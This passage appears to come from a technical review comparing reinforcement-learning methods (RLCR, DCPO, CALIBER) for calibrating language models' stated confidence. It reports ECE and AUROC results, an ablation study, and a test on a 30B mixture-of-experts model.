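| 30B, RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B, DCPO-lite | 81.7% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.374 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

CALIBER was clearly the best calibrated on mathematics at 7B, but at 30B the three trained methods were almost equal. Its advantage was more consistent on new kinds of question, where it had the lowest ECE in five of six comparisons. The team chose each method's checkpoint using the same mathematics questions they report results on, which makes the mathematics results look slightly better than they should but doesn't affect the results on new kinds of question.

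RLCR lowered both models' accuracy on mathematics by less than one point, which again suggests that combined rewards need not reduce accuracy much. But the 30B model scored only 42.8% on GPQA's science questions with RLCR, compared with 59.9% with the ordinary reward, so accuracy on familiar questions doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. CALIBER's 7B model scored 0.9 points lower on mathematics than the model trained with the ordinary reward, perhaps because it received the correctness reward for only the last 100 steps.

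The team swapped the targets to test whether they mattered. The swap raised ECE in all six comparisons on new kinds of question, for example from 0.025 to 0.143 for the 30B model on GPQA. On mathematics, it hardly changed ECE at 7B (0.024 compared with 0.028), though it lowered AUROC from 0.806 to 0.790. The mathematics result is plausible because a model that reports only how often it solves a question can be calibrated on average, even if it does not use signs that a particular answer is wrong.

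The confidence a model states before reasoning seems less useful by itself. In a simplified version of another method, which asks for confidence only at that point, the 30B model had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics but an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than guessing. On new kinds of question, CALIBER's 7B model revised its first estimate slightly in the right direction, raising it by an average of 5.0 points for right answers and lowering it by an average of 3.6 for wrong ones.

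### Comparing the methods

The accuracy column gives the difference from the same team's ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Method | What the confidence estimates | Extra output | Change in accuracy | ECE on new kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Whether this answer is right | A number, usually with an analysis | −0.9 points on HotpotQA, −0.2 on mathematics | 0.21 and 0.25 (averages) |
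| Stated confidence with a threshold | Whether this answer is right | A number | +3.4 points on BeyondAIME | 0.46 on SimpleQA |
| Critic's prediction | Whether this answer is right | None, but the critic must run too | +2.6 points on BeyondAIME | 0.67 on SimpleQA |
| DCPO | A mixture of success rate and this answer | A number | +0.4 points on mathematics | Not tested |
| CALIBER | Success rate, then this answer | Two numbers | −0.9 points at 7B, −1.6 at 30B | 0.03 to 0.40 |

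These figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of the methods needs repeated samples after training, so they take much less compute in use than measuring agreement between samples. DCPO and CALIBER need several runs per question during training to estimate the success rate, but GRPO already generates those runs. If a developer has labelled questions from the intended use, fitting a correction curve afterwards is still simpler than retraining the model.

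On SimpleQA, ECE was still at least 0.29 after training with every method tested, mostly because the models were far too confident about facts they didn't know. Training on mathematics or HotpotQA taught them to express more doubt in general, but not to recognise reliably when they lacked the relevant knowledge. Damani and colleagues suggest that a wider range of training questions might help.

### A test on a mixture-of-experts model

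CALIBER's 30B model uses the architecture of North Mini Code. Cohere's *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts design that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token and has a router that selects eight of 128 experts. RLCR, DCPO-lite and CALIBER each cut the model's ECE on mathematics from 0.162 to below 0.03. Calibration rewards can therefore improve calibration in a model with top-k routing, without the probabilistic routers that Li and Wicker proposed.

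The experiment doesn't show whether routing makes this training easier or harder. The dense 7B model also differs from the 30B model in size and earlier training, and the team didn't examine the router. Damani et al., Ma et al. and Wu et al. trained only dense models.
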